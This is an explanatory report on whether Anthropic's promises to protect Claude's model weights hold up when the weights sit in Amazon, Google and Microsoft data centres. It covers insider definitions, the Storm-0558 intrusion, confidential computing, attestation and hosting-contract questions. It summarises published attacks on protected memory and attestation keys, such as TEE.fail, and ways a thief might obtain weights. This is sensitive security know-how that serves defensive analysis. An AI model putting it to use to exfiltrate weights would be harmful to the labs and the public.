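Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise to withstand corporate espionage teams. He reasoned that weights can be no more secure than the company that hosts them. Anthropic had made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so Habryka concluded that the promise covered them too.

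He then argued that the weights were in these three companies' ordinary data centres. He doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras there, or access logs that the provider could not alter. If a senior executive at one of the companies wanted the weights, a team could go to the machines and then change the records. The team could also redirect a new copy of the model to a machine it controlled.

Finally, Habryka argued that such a team could copy the weights from a running machine's memory, which is very hard to protect from someone with unlimited physical access. He pointed to a paper in which Anthropic described the necessary safeguards, most of which were not standard in data centres. If he was right about all this, Anthropic was not highly protected against some of the espionage teams it had promised to withstand.

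Habryka objected that Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver. He did not think a theft was likely, and he did not consider Anthropic's choice of hosts especially reckless. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

To show how theft might become tempting, Habryka imagined that 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best AI model, and that stealing a rival's weights raised its chance of having that model by 10 percentage points. The theft would then be worth 0.3 × 0.1, or 3% of the company's value. With a 10% chance of getting caught, it would be worthwhile only if exposure cost Microsoft less than 30% of its value. Exposure could send executives to prison and drive away cloud customers, so theft is a poor bet even on his assumptions.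 He replied to such objections by citing Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests despite risking enormous penalties.

An attempt is unlikely, which makes Anthropic's choice of hosts easier to defend. But this does not show whether the company kept its promise, because Anthropic had listed the attackers it could withstand, whether or not they were likely to try.

### Whether the weights are on the providers' machines

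Habryka inferred the location of the weights from where customers could buy access to Claude. This is weak evidence, because a cloud platform can forward a request from one region to machines in another, or to another company's data centre. The customer may notice only a slight delay.

Habryka's conclusion is sound for Amazon and Google, but for a different reason: Anthropic has confirmed that it trains and runs Claude on both companies' chips. The evidence about Microsoft was much weaker when he published his argument, on the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia. Claude's availability on Microsoft's sales platform did not show that the weights were in Azure, but Microsoft has since stated that the Claude models in its service run there.

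Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure as "surfaces" for its main models, alongside its own direct service. The list shows where customers can reach a model, but not how many data centres hold a copy. Anthropic also has not said publicly whether the machines are in ordinary halls or in areas with extra protection.

Habryka may also have underestimated the providers' defences against their own staff. Amazon, for example, designed its Nitro system to keep its employees out of customers' data. His premise about hosting now looks right for all three companies, but his claim that an executive's team could easily extract the weights is still unproven.

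### Who counts as an insider

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions for the partners Habryka named. Clinton would not discuss particular partnerships.

Holden Karnofsky, who works on the RSP at Anthropic, replied that the threat Habryka described was out of scope, and that the May 2025 revision made this clear. He also doubted that these companies had teams assigned, with executives' support, to steal from partners. At this level of AI capability, he was mainly worried about individuals and small groups of terrorists.

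The two replies are compatible. Anthropic could apply every ASL-3 protection at Amazon and still be unable to stop Amazon's executives, if ASL-3 was never meant to stop them. But this defence works only if a provider's executives and staff count as sophisticated insiders, and Habryka thought "insiders" clearly meant people who worked for Anthropic.

Karnofsky cited a CISA definition that seemed to support a broader meaning of "insider". The footnote also defines sophisticated insiders by what they can access and does not mention their employer. Habryka objected that the broader meaning would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, when most readers would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights.

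He then said he had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights. He did not know why the footnote referred to systems that process the weights. The difference matters because a data centre technician may be able to reach a machine that runs Claude without permission to open the weights.

| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | Is a theft that the host's executives order covered? | Is a criminal gang that hacks the host covered? |
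|---|---|---|
| Only people who work for Anthropic (Habryka's reading) | Yes | Yes |
| Anyone with access to systems that process the weights (the footnote read broadly) | Probably not | Yes |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights (Karnofsky's clarification) | Yes, unless those involved have such access | Yes |

Habryka has the better argument about the wording. The footnote is attached to "internal employees", and when Anthropic explained the exclusion, it discussed only the small number of employees who might be able to steal a model. On the broad reading, a promise to withstand corporate espionage would not cover espionage by the three companies with the easiest access to the machines. Karnofsky's clarification avoids that result but again raises Habryka's question of whether people without authorised access could take the weights anyway. Karnofsky guessed that this would be quite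 difficult, though he was not personally confident.

Under the policy, if the text was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of carrying out the policy, and would aim to clarify the wording in the next update. Karnofsky said he would argue for a clarification or revision.

### When a provider loses the weights to someone else

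Most of the dispute was about a provider that takes the weights for itself. In the Storm-0558 case, outside attackers stole customers' data from Microsoft, and who counts as an insider hardly matters for that kind of failure. Under any of the three readings, Anthropic's promise to withstand attackers would cover a criminal gang that broke into Microsoft and copied Claude's weights.

Habryka raised this possibility in a postscript about the new Microsoft partnership. He wrote that people generally regarded Microsoft's data centres as substantially less secure than Google's or Amazon's. He guessed, but stressed that he was uncertain, that many attackers without a state's abilities could now get the weights. If so, Anthropic would be breaking its promise far more seriously than in the case of a dishonest executive.

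Habryka credited Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, with prompting him to publish. Brundage had expressed concern about the issue, but Habryka did not repeat Brundage's reasons or give any evidence for Microsoft's poor reputation. Brundage shared Habryka's worry, but this adds little evidence that the worry was justified.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's findings support a narrower claim than Habryka's. They show that Microsoft lacked controls that its rivals had in 2023 and that a state-backed group got past its defences, but not that an ordinary criminal gang could have done the same. The weaknesses the board documented were in Microsoft's identity systems, whereas Habryka was writing about its data centres.

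Anthropic's promise would probably not have covered an attack like Storm-0558's, so a repeat of the 2023 intrusion could expose Claude's weights without Anthropic breaking that promise. If the group had used a stolen signing key to go after the weights, it would have been a state programme targeting Anthropic through a novel chain of attacks, which the policy excluded. The exclusion of state-compromised insiders might also apply if a provider's staff count as insiders, since the hackers may have reached the key through an engineer's account.

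A state group might instead steal a provider's key to spy on many customers and come across a lab's storage by chance. It would have chosen its victims broadly, but its technique would still be novel. Anthropic defined untargeted techniques as those that are "not novel attack chains", so this case was probably out of scope too.

The Actor-token flaw that Dirk-jan Mollema found in 2025 supports Habryka's postscript better, because exploiting it would have required neither a stolen key nor a government's resources. Anthropic's promise excluded about ten state-backed groups, but it would have covered an attack by a criminal who found the same flaw. However, Mollema reported the flaw before Claude was on sale through Azure, and nobody has shown that it would have given an attacker access to Anthropic's storage.

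Criminals also often take over the account of someone who already has access. A policy that excludes sophisticated insiders but covers criminals who steal their credentials still needs controls that work against both, because their activity on a computer system looks much the same. A lab that relaxes its defences against insiders may therefore weaken its defences against outsiders too.

### What replaced the promise in 2026

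Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions had required Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) said one reason for the change was that a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible, and cited RAND's judgement that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

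In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that he expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. But a reader could compare the old list of attackers with the company's conduct, as Habryka did.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and seems to be the latest version. It has no list of attackers and no clause about partners' environments. For models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February without settling who counts as an insider, and it removed the disputed footnote without clarifying it.

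The February Risk Report, one of the reports Anthropic now publishes every three to six months, uses the same definition. Anthropic still counts corporate espionage among the threats it protects against and still excludes sophisticated insiders, whom it defines by their access to systems that process the weights. Habryka's question therefore applies to this report almost unchanged.

The new document binds Anthropic less tightly, however. Under version 3.4, the company must either keep its practices in line with the protections described in a Risk Report or report noteworthy changes, usually in a later Risk Report. A host could become less secure without Anthropic breaking the policy, as long as Anthropic disclosed any important change in its own protections. The Responsible Scaling Officer must still review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.

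The February report names cloud infrastructure compromise as one of six types of attack that Anthropic considers. It also describes ten controls, and they would differ in their value against a forged token:

- Anthropic rejects requests for sensitive resources from outside approved networks, even if the credentials are valid. Storm-0558 used rented servers, so this rule could have stopped a similar attempt if the provider's software enforced it correctly.
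- People with privileged cloud accounts must sign in again every hour. This limits the use of a stolen token but not of a stolen signing key, because the thief can forge a new token whenever the old one expires.
- Anthropic uses the cloud's own policy tools to keep anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. An intruder with control of the provider's systems might be able to switch this rule off.

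Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report still excludes sophisticated insiders and state hackers who use novel attacks. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, Anthropic states that no frontier AI developer can currently withstand them. Anthropic also expects securing weights to become harder as it adds computing from providers with "uneven security maturity", in the blogger's paraphrase. Its newest hosts include SpaceX and Volta.

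This admission is more useful than a general assurance that every cloud meets the same standard, but readers cannot tell which providers Anthropic considers immature. The public version also omits caveats about six of the ten controls and does not identify the six. Under version 3.4, Anthropic can withhold details to protect public safety or to honour contracts with other companies, so a provider's confidentiality terms could keep its weaknesses out of a Risk Report.

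The models that need protection have meanwhile become more capable. The August report disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that its theft would be extremely bad and objected that Anthropic was still taking only ASL-3 precautions. When Anthropic gave its reasons in 2025 for excluding some attackers, it assumed a model whose main danger was helping people with little expertise. Those reasons are less convincing for a model that a rival state would want for its own research.

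Anthropic's recommendations to the industry are more demanding. Once AI can automate AI research, Anthropic wants developers to reach roughly RAND's fourth security level, which is meant to protect against state hackers. It also wants them to withstand malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the developer's chief executive. The text mentions employees and contractors but does not specify whether these include a cloud provider's staff. Anthropic does not commit to meeting the recommendations unilaterally.

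One of these recommendations could even lead a lab to guard less against its host. Anthropic suggests that companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. Google develops frontier models and also hosts Claude, so under such a regime Anthropic would have less reason to worry that Google might take its weights, though the risk of hackers breaking into Google would be unchanged.

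### OpenAI and Google

According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its RSP within months of the first version. Their relationships with their hosts are quite different from Anthropic's, so the same promise would mean something different at each company.

Microsoft, OpenAI's original host, has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. It also sells those models through Azure, so it presumably has working copies of the weights. Habryka's worry that an executive might order a theft therefore hardly applies to Microsoft for the models the licence covers. It still applies to OpenAI's other hosts, unless they have similar rights.

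The licence doesn't reduce the risk that hackers will steal the weights from Microsoft, and it may make that risk harder for OpenAI to control. Anthropic could respond to a bad report on Microsoft by removing Claude from Azure, but even if OpenAI moved all its own computing elsewhere, it would still have to rely on Microsoft to protect any copies Microsoft keeps under the licence. A security promise from OpenAI would therefore be incomplete if it covered only the machines OpenAI rents.

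Google runs its Gemini models in its own data centres, so the lab and the host have the same management. The question of whether the host's executives might steal from the lab therefore doesn't arise, and the data centre engineers are clearly company insiders. The board's favourable account of Google's identity system also applies more directly to Gemini than to an outside lab's model, though that account is based largely on what Google told the board.

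Google also has no separate customer that might notice if hackers copied Gemini's weights from one of its data centres, so its own staff would have to spot the theft. An outside lab with good logs, by contrast, might catch an intrusion that its cloud provider had missed, as the State Department did in 2023.

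## Technical checks that reduce the need for trust

A lab that keeps its weights with a cloud provider can rely less on the provider's conduct if it can check how the provider's machines protect them. A contract can forbid the provider's engineers to read the memory the lab uses, but this works only if every engineer obeys. If the hardware encrypts that memory with a key no engineer has, an engineer who disobeys sees only scrambled data. The lab can also demand evidence that the encryption is on before it sends any weights. It still has to trust the hardware maker, but it depends much less on the provider's staff.

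Confidential computing relies on hardware of this kind. A processor sets aside a protected area, often a whole virtual machine, and encrypts its memory with a key that the provider's software never receives. It also switches off debugging tools that could reveal what a program is doing. Attestation provides evidence of which software the hardware has loaded. The hardware signs a statement identifying that software, and a remote computer can check the signature.

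### Releasing the key only to the right machine

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a way to run a finished model on a provider's machines without letting the provider read the weights. Pattern Labs is an AI security company. In outline, the design works like this:

1. The lab encrypts the weights and uploads the encrypted file to the provider's storage. The key stays in a key service, a system that releases keys only under set rules.
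2. The provider starts a protected machine with a small program, the loader. The loader contains no secrets, so the lab, the provider and even the model's users can inspect its code.
3. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software on the machine. On AMD's chips this is a 384-bit number, and changing one character of the software would change it.
4. The loader creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and keeps the private one in protected memory.
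5. The hardware signs a statement that contains the fingerprint and the public key, and the loader sends it to the key service.
6. The key service checks that genuine hardware signed the statement and that the fingerprint is on the lab's list of approved software. If so, it encrypts the weights' key with the loader's public key and sends it back.
7. The loader recovers the key, decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts answering users.

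All these messages pass through the provider's network. Anyone on that network can copy the key service's reply, but only the loader has the private key needed to read it.

A fingerprint identifies the software but doesn't show whether it is safe. If the approved loader has a bug that leaks weights, it will still pass every check. Someone could also tamper with the loader while the lab is building it, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that several parties build the same source code separately and compare the results.

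The lab also has to take old versions off its approved list. If it leaves a version there after finding a flaw in it, a thief can start that version, obtain the key and use the flaw to extract the weights. Microsoft made a similar mistake with its 2016 signing key, which its services still accepted two years after the key was due to be retired.

### Where the lab keeps the key

The design depends heavily on who controls the key service. The paper compares three locations.

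| Location of the key service | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own key service, in the lab's account | Easy to use, often with built-in attestation checks | The provider, or an intruder with an administrator's access, can change the rules |
| A machine the lab controls, outside the provider's cloud | The provider cannot change the rules | The lab has to protect the keys and check attestations correctly by itself |
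| Inside the protected area | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build, because some protected machines have no permanent storage |

If a lab uses Amazon's key service, a thief who takes over an administrator's account could find the encrypted weights in storage, edit the key's rules to add a new user, and decrypt the file without defeating any protected hardware. A lab that chooses this option for convenience may therefore get little protection from the rest of the design.

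A lab that runs its own key service takes on a job like the one Microsoft neglected. It has to guard a few very valuable secrets for years, replace them and log every use. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline for especially dangerous models and connecting it only when a machine needs to load the weights. If the service is connected for ten minutes a day, an intruder can reach it about 0.7% of the time. A lab that starts new machines all day to keep up with demand would gain much less from this.

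According to the paper, RAND's top two security levels effectively require the third option. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which announced the paper, says the company is "researching and building" this technology and gives the security of weights as one of two main reasons. It does not say that Claude already runs this way.

### A forged token

The design would help a great deal against an attack like Storm-0558's if the lab ran its own key service. An attacker who opened the lab's storage with a forged token would get only the encrypted file, because the key service requires an attestation instead of a token.

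The thief could also use a forged administrator's token to start a protected machine in the lab's tenant. If the thief loaded different software, the machine's fingerprint would not match and the key service would withhold the key. If the thief loaded the approved software, the machine would receive the key but would only answer questions. The thief could then use the model until someone noticed and the lab ended the access.

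The protection fails if the thief can use the same forged token to access the lab's key service or edit the list of approved software, so the lab's engineers should not sign in to either through the provider's identity system.

The encrypted file also has some value to a thief, who can open it if the key ever leaks or someone breaks the encryption. The lab can re-encrypt its own copy with a new key, but this does not protect the stolen copy.

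A thief might also look for the weights elsewhere. The paper deals only with running finished models, and it warns that an insecure backup could defeat the whole design. During training and research, the weights usually exist in readable form on other machines, where researchers need to run new code before anyone has had time to audit it. The paper suggests either training inside protected machines or destroying the readable copies once the model is ready. Until a lab takes one of these steps, it still needs limits on outgoing data and strict control over who can reach its research systems.

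### A rogue technician and a hostile provider

An employee with full control of the provider's software can normally read a customer's memory, but on a protected machine they would see encrypted data. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's version of the technology treats the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical computer among tenants, as an adversary. The hardware also detects attempts to swap or replay pieces of the encrypted memory. The employee can still switch the machine off, because no chip can guarantee service against someone who controls the power.

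Technicians who can open a running server are a greater danger, because AMD's design assumes that whoever houses the machine will not physically tamper with it. The provider usually houses the machine and runs its hypervisor. Asad and colleagues point out that the customer is then trusting the company with the hardware while distrusting it with the software.

This makes the design much weaker against a hostile provider than against a hacked one. Intruders in the control plane can do what the provider can do through software, but they normally cannot touch the hardware. The team acting on an executive's orders in Oliver Habryka's scenario could touch it. The design would still make such a theft harder, because the executive would need more accomplices than for quietly copying the weights from storage, and they would leave more evidence.

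### Attacks on protected memory

Researchers showed in 2025 that physical tampering was cheaper than many people had assumed. In two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, the attacker places a small device between a server's memory modules and their slots. Both exploit a weakness in how current server processors encrypt memory, which is that writing the same data to the same address twice gives the same encrypted result. Someone who can watch or redirect the memory traffic can gradually learn secrets from these repetitions.

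Researchers built the TEE.fail device from ordinary electronics for less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). They extracted keys from Intel's and AMD's protected machines, including, in some cases, secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. With attestation keys from Intel machines, they also defeated Nvidia's protections for AI chips, so workloads could run unprotected while appearing protected.

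SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to release a fix. The companies never meant their technology to withstand physical attacks, so by their own definition it hadn't failed. AMD did respond to a related attack, BadRAM, by adding a check for suspicious memory when a server starts, but *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that a later low-cost device got past this kind of check. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, thinks a robust repair requires changes to the processor's encryption hardware and is not realistic as of 2026.

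These results matter for RAND's higher security levels, which call for hardware that can resist physical attack. Current server processors apparently cannot do so alone, so the lab or its host has to add locks, cameras and searches. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built facilities with restricted physical access, limited connections and fixed software. It argues that developers could build them today with proven technology, but recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because the restrictions make them unsuitable for general use.

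### Attestation keys are signing keys too

An attestation is only as reliable as the key that signs it. Someone who steals the key can sign a false statement that a machine is running the lab's approved software, much as Storm-0558 forged tokens for people who had never signed in.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack, requiring no physical access, that extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys on EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. A customer using AMD's technology needs to trust far fewer parties than an ordinary cloud customer, but it relies heavily on AMD's factories, its firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip) and its care of its own root keys.

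One stolen attestation key should do less damage than Microsoft's consumer key did, because each processor has its own. But if the lab's key service accepts a statement from any genuine processor, a thief could buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and use it to request the key that decrypts the weights. With a forged token that opened the lab's storage, the thief could then get a readable copy without anyone entering the data centre. The key service's flaw would closely resemble the missing issuer check in Exchange Online.

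The remedy is to accept only particular processors. In Sakurai's design, the organisation that runs a machine signs a certificate containing the processor's unique number, and the key service compares that number with the one in the attestation. A thief's own server would fail this check, which took about five milliseconds in tests on Intel machines. Intel has a similar system for its own processors, and AMD issues special attestation keys to registered cloud providers.

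All these remedies rely on the provider to keep an accurate list of its machines and to keep attackers out of the buildings that house them. A lab that adopted confidential computing to avoid trusting its host would therefore still have to trust it with these narrower tasks, but would no longer rely on it to check every access token correctly.

### What Amazon promises about Nitro

Amazon offers customers a different assurance, based on the Nitro System that its cloud has run on for most of a decade. Nitro combines Amazon's own circuit cards, a security chip and a deliberately small hypervisor. AWS states that "there is no mechanism for any system or person" to log in to Nitro servers or read the memory of customers' machines. Staff can maintain the servers only through a limited set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data. According to AWSInsider (2024), Amazon also applies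 the claim to machines with its Trainium chips and names model weights among the data covered.

Amazon hired NCC Group, a British security company, to examine the Nitro System's design in late 2022 and early 2023. *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, an announcement by Liguori, an Amazon vice president, quotes NCC Group's finding of "no gaps in the Nitro System" that would compromise Amazon's security claims. The seven claims included that no employee can log in to a server, that Amazon always logs the use of administrative commands, and that nobody can install software directly.

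*Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the French edition of the review, is based mainly on interviews with Amazon's engineers and documents Amazon supplied. Redford and Kuan did no practical testing and did not assess the hypervisor, the Nitro cards, the firmware or the physical security of the data centres. They could not vouch for the accuracy of what Amazon told them or confirm that the finished system matched the design.

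A review based on documents and interviews would probably have missed the flaw that Storm-0558 exploited, because Microsoft's documents required the missing check and its mail developers thought it was in place.

Amazon's staff send administrative commands using short-lived bearer tokens, which someone might forge. But if no command returns customer data, a forged token would give an attacker little to steal. Redford and Kuan compared the likely damage from a malicious operator to that of a small hardware failure, partly because Amazon limits how many machines each person can affect. If Amazon built what it described, leaving out commands that could expose customer data is a better defence than carefully guarding them.

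Amazon has added to its evidence since the review. In presentation slides, AWS (2026) refers to a "mathematical proof of correctness" and a public white paper on the software that isolates customers from each other. Such a proof could be much stronger evidence than interviews, as long as the servers run the code that Amazon proved correct. According to the slides, Amazon has also written the limits on staff access into its service terms. A lab could sue if Amazon broke those terms, but a court could not get the lab's weights back.

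Nitro's limits on staff don't protect a customer from someone who poses as that customer. A thief with a forged token in the name of a lab's administrator could do whatever the administrator could. To guard against this, a lab needs a feature like Nitro Enclaves, which provides sealed-off areas with attestation. However, Amazon designs the underlying hardware, so the lab would be relying on Amazon's evidence about its own machines, which is useful against a dishonest employee but of little use if Amazon itself is dishonest.

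### Which AI chips support these protections

The protected area has to include the graphics chips, since they hold the weights in readable form. Nvidia has built confidential computing into its data centre chips since the H100. Nvidia says its newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection across a full rack of 72 graphics chips. These racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle in July (Mitchell, 2026, *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*). GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* lists Azure, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI among the clouds adopting Nvidia's security technology.

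Much of Anthropic's computing runs on other chips. The newsletter writer elsiejang1 states in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's AI chips, called TPUs, do not yet support confidential computing. Amazon's Trainium has the Nitro restrictions on staff, which are a different protection from encrypted memory on the chip. A lab can attach a chip without built-in support to a protected machine, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight" because the data travel to the chip unencrypted. A lab that uses several kinds of chip may therefore protect its weights well in one data centre and poorly in another.

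Speed used to be a good reason to leave these protections off. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured how much the protections slow a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Each test ran twice on the same machine, once with the protections on and once with them off.

| Task | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one chip, with adapted software | Under 1% |
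| Running a large model on four chips | About 1.5% |
| Running the same model on eight chips | About 3% |
| Running models with standard or badly matched settings | 30% to 40% |
| Training a model on eight chips | 10% to 13% |

The calculations ran at almost full speed, and the delays came from encrypting communication. Each instruction sent to a chip took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a simulated step of text generation with about 181 separate instructions, the protections made the chip 2.4 times slower. When the software bundled the instructions, the slowdown fell to 4%.

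If all of Anthropic's $5.6 billion computing bill for the second quarter of 2026 had gone to running models on machines like these, making up for a 3% loss would have cost about $170 million, which is small next to the value of the weights. Training on them is harder to justify on cost alone, since a 100-day run would take roughly 110 to 115 days.

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, did not test whether the protections keep anyone out. They ran the benchmark on a single server, and they expect communication between servers to be harder to protect. Frontier labs train on many thousands of chips in many servers, so their overhead could be quite different.

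### What Apple obtained from Google

Apple has recently shown how much a determined customer can get from a large cloud provider. In June 2026, it announced that some of its AI features would run on Google's cloud, using Nvidia chips and Intel processors. Many of the measures meant to keep Apple users' requests private would also protect a lab's weights.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a permanent, tamper-evident record of every piece of Google hardware in the service. Apple's devices will send data only to software that Apple has approved, and Apple will publish that software for researchers to inspect. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Apple and Google also developed open-source software for the underlying machines. Apple states that it does not rely solely on confidential computing, which seems wise after the attacks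 of 2025.

Apple also requires attestation based on at least two independent vendors' hardware for parts that could leak users' data. If each vendor's system had a 1% chance of failing in a given year and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.01%. The real benefit is probably smaller because a failure at one vendor can spread to another. TEE.fail, for example, used Intel attestation keys to defeat Nvidia's protections.

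Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer, and a company's description of its own system is not an independent test. But Google accepted these conditions even though it competes with Apple in smartphones. Anthropic and OpenAI could ask their hosts to accept the same conditions.

### Questions for a hosting contract

A lab can use attestation to check what software a machine is running, but not how old the provider's signing keys are or whether the provider would admit to a break-in. The lab needs a contract to cover those, and the Cyber Safety Review Board's findings suggest what to put in it.

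Voluntary disclosure leaves much to the provider's discretion. The Atlantic Council brief notes that Microsoft and Google both promised in 2024 to publish catalogue entries for critical flaws in their clouds, but each company decides which flaws are critical. The brief also cites Oracle's statements about a 2025 incident as an example of how a company can avoid acknowledging a problem when no rule requires it to.

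A lab can check some of the answers to the questions below without the provider's help. For example, it could set up two test tenants and try to use a token from one to access the other, as Dirk-jan Mollema did when he found the Actor-token flaw.

| Question for the provider | What happened at Microsoft | Can the lab verify the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| How old are your signing keys, and how often do you replace them? | A 2016 key still worked in 2023 | Partly. Public key lists show how long a key stays in use, but the lab must trust the provider about where it stores the private key |
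| What could someone open with any single key? | A consumer key opened business and government email | Partly. Tests between the lab's own tenants can reveal a flaw but cannot rule one out |
| Will you log your own staff's access to our data and show us the log? | Victims could not see all the records Microsoft held | Partly. The lab can check that a visit it requested appears, but must trust the provider to record the others |
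| How long will you keep the logs? | Microsoft had no logs of the key's theft | Yes for logs the lab receives, which it can also copy. It must trust the provider about internal logs |
| How soon will you tell us about a break-in, including one that may not affect us? | Microsoft delayed contacting CISA until it was surer of the details | No. The lab would learn of a broken promise only if the incident came out another way |
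| How soon will you correct a statement you know to be wrong? | Microsoft took 188 days to correct its account of the theft | No. Only the provider knows when it discovered the error |
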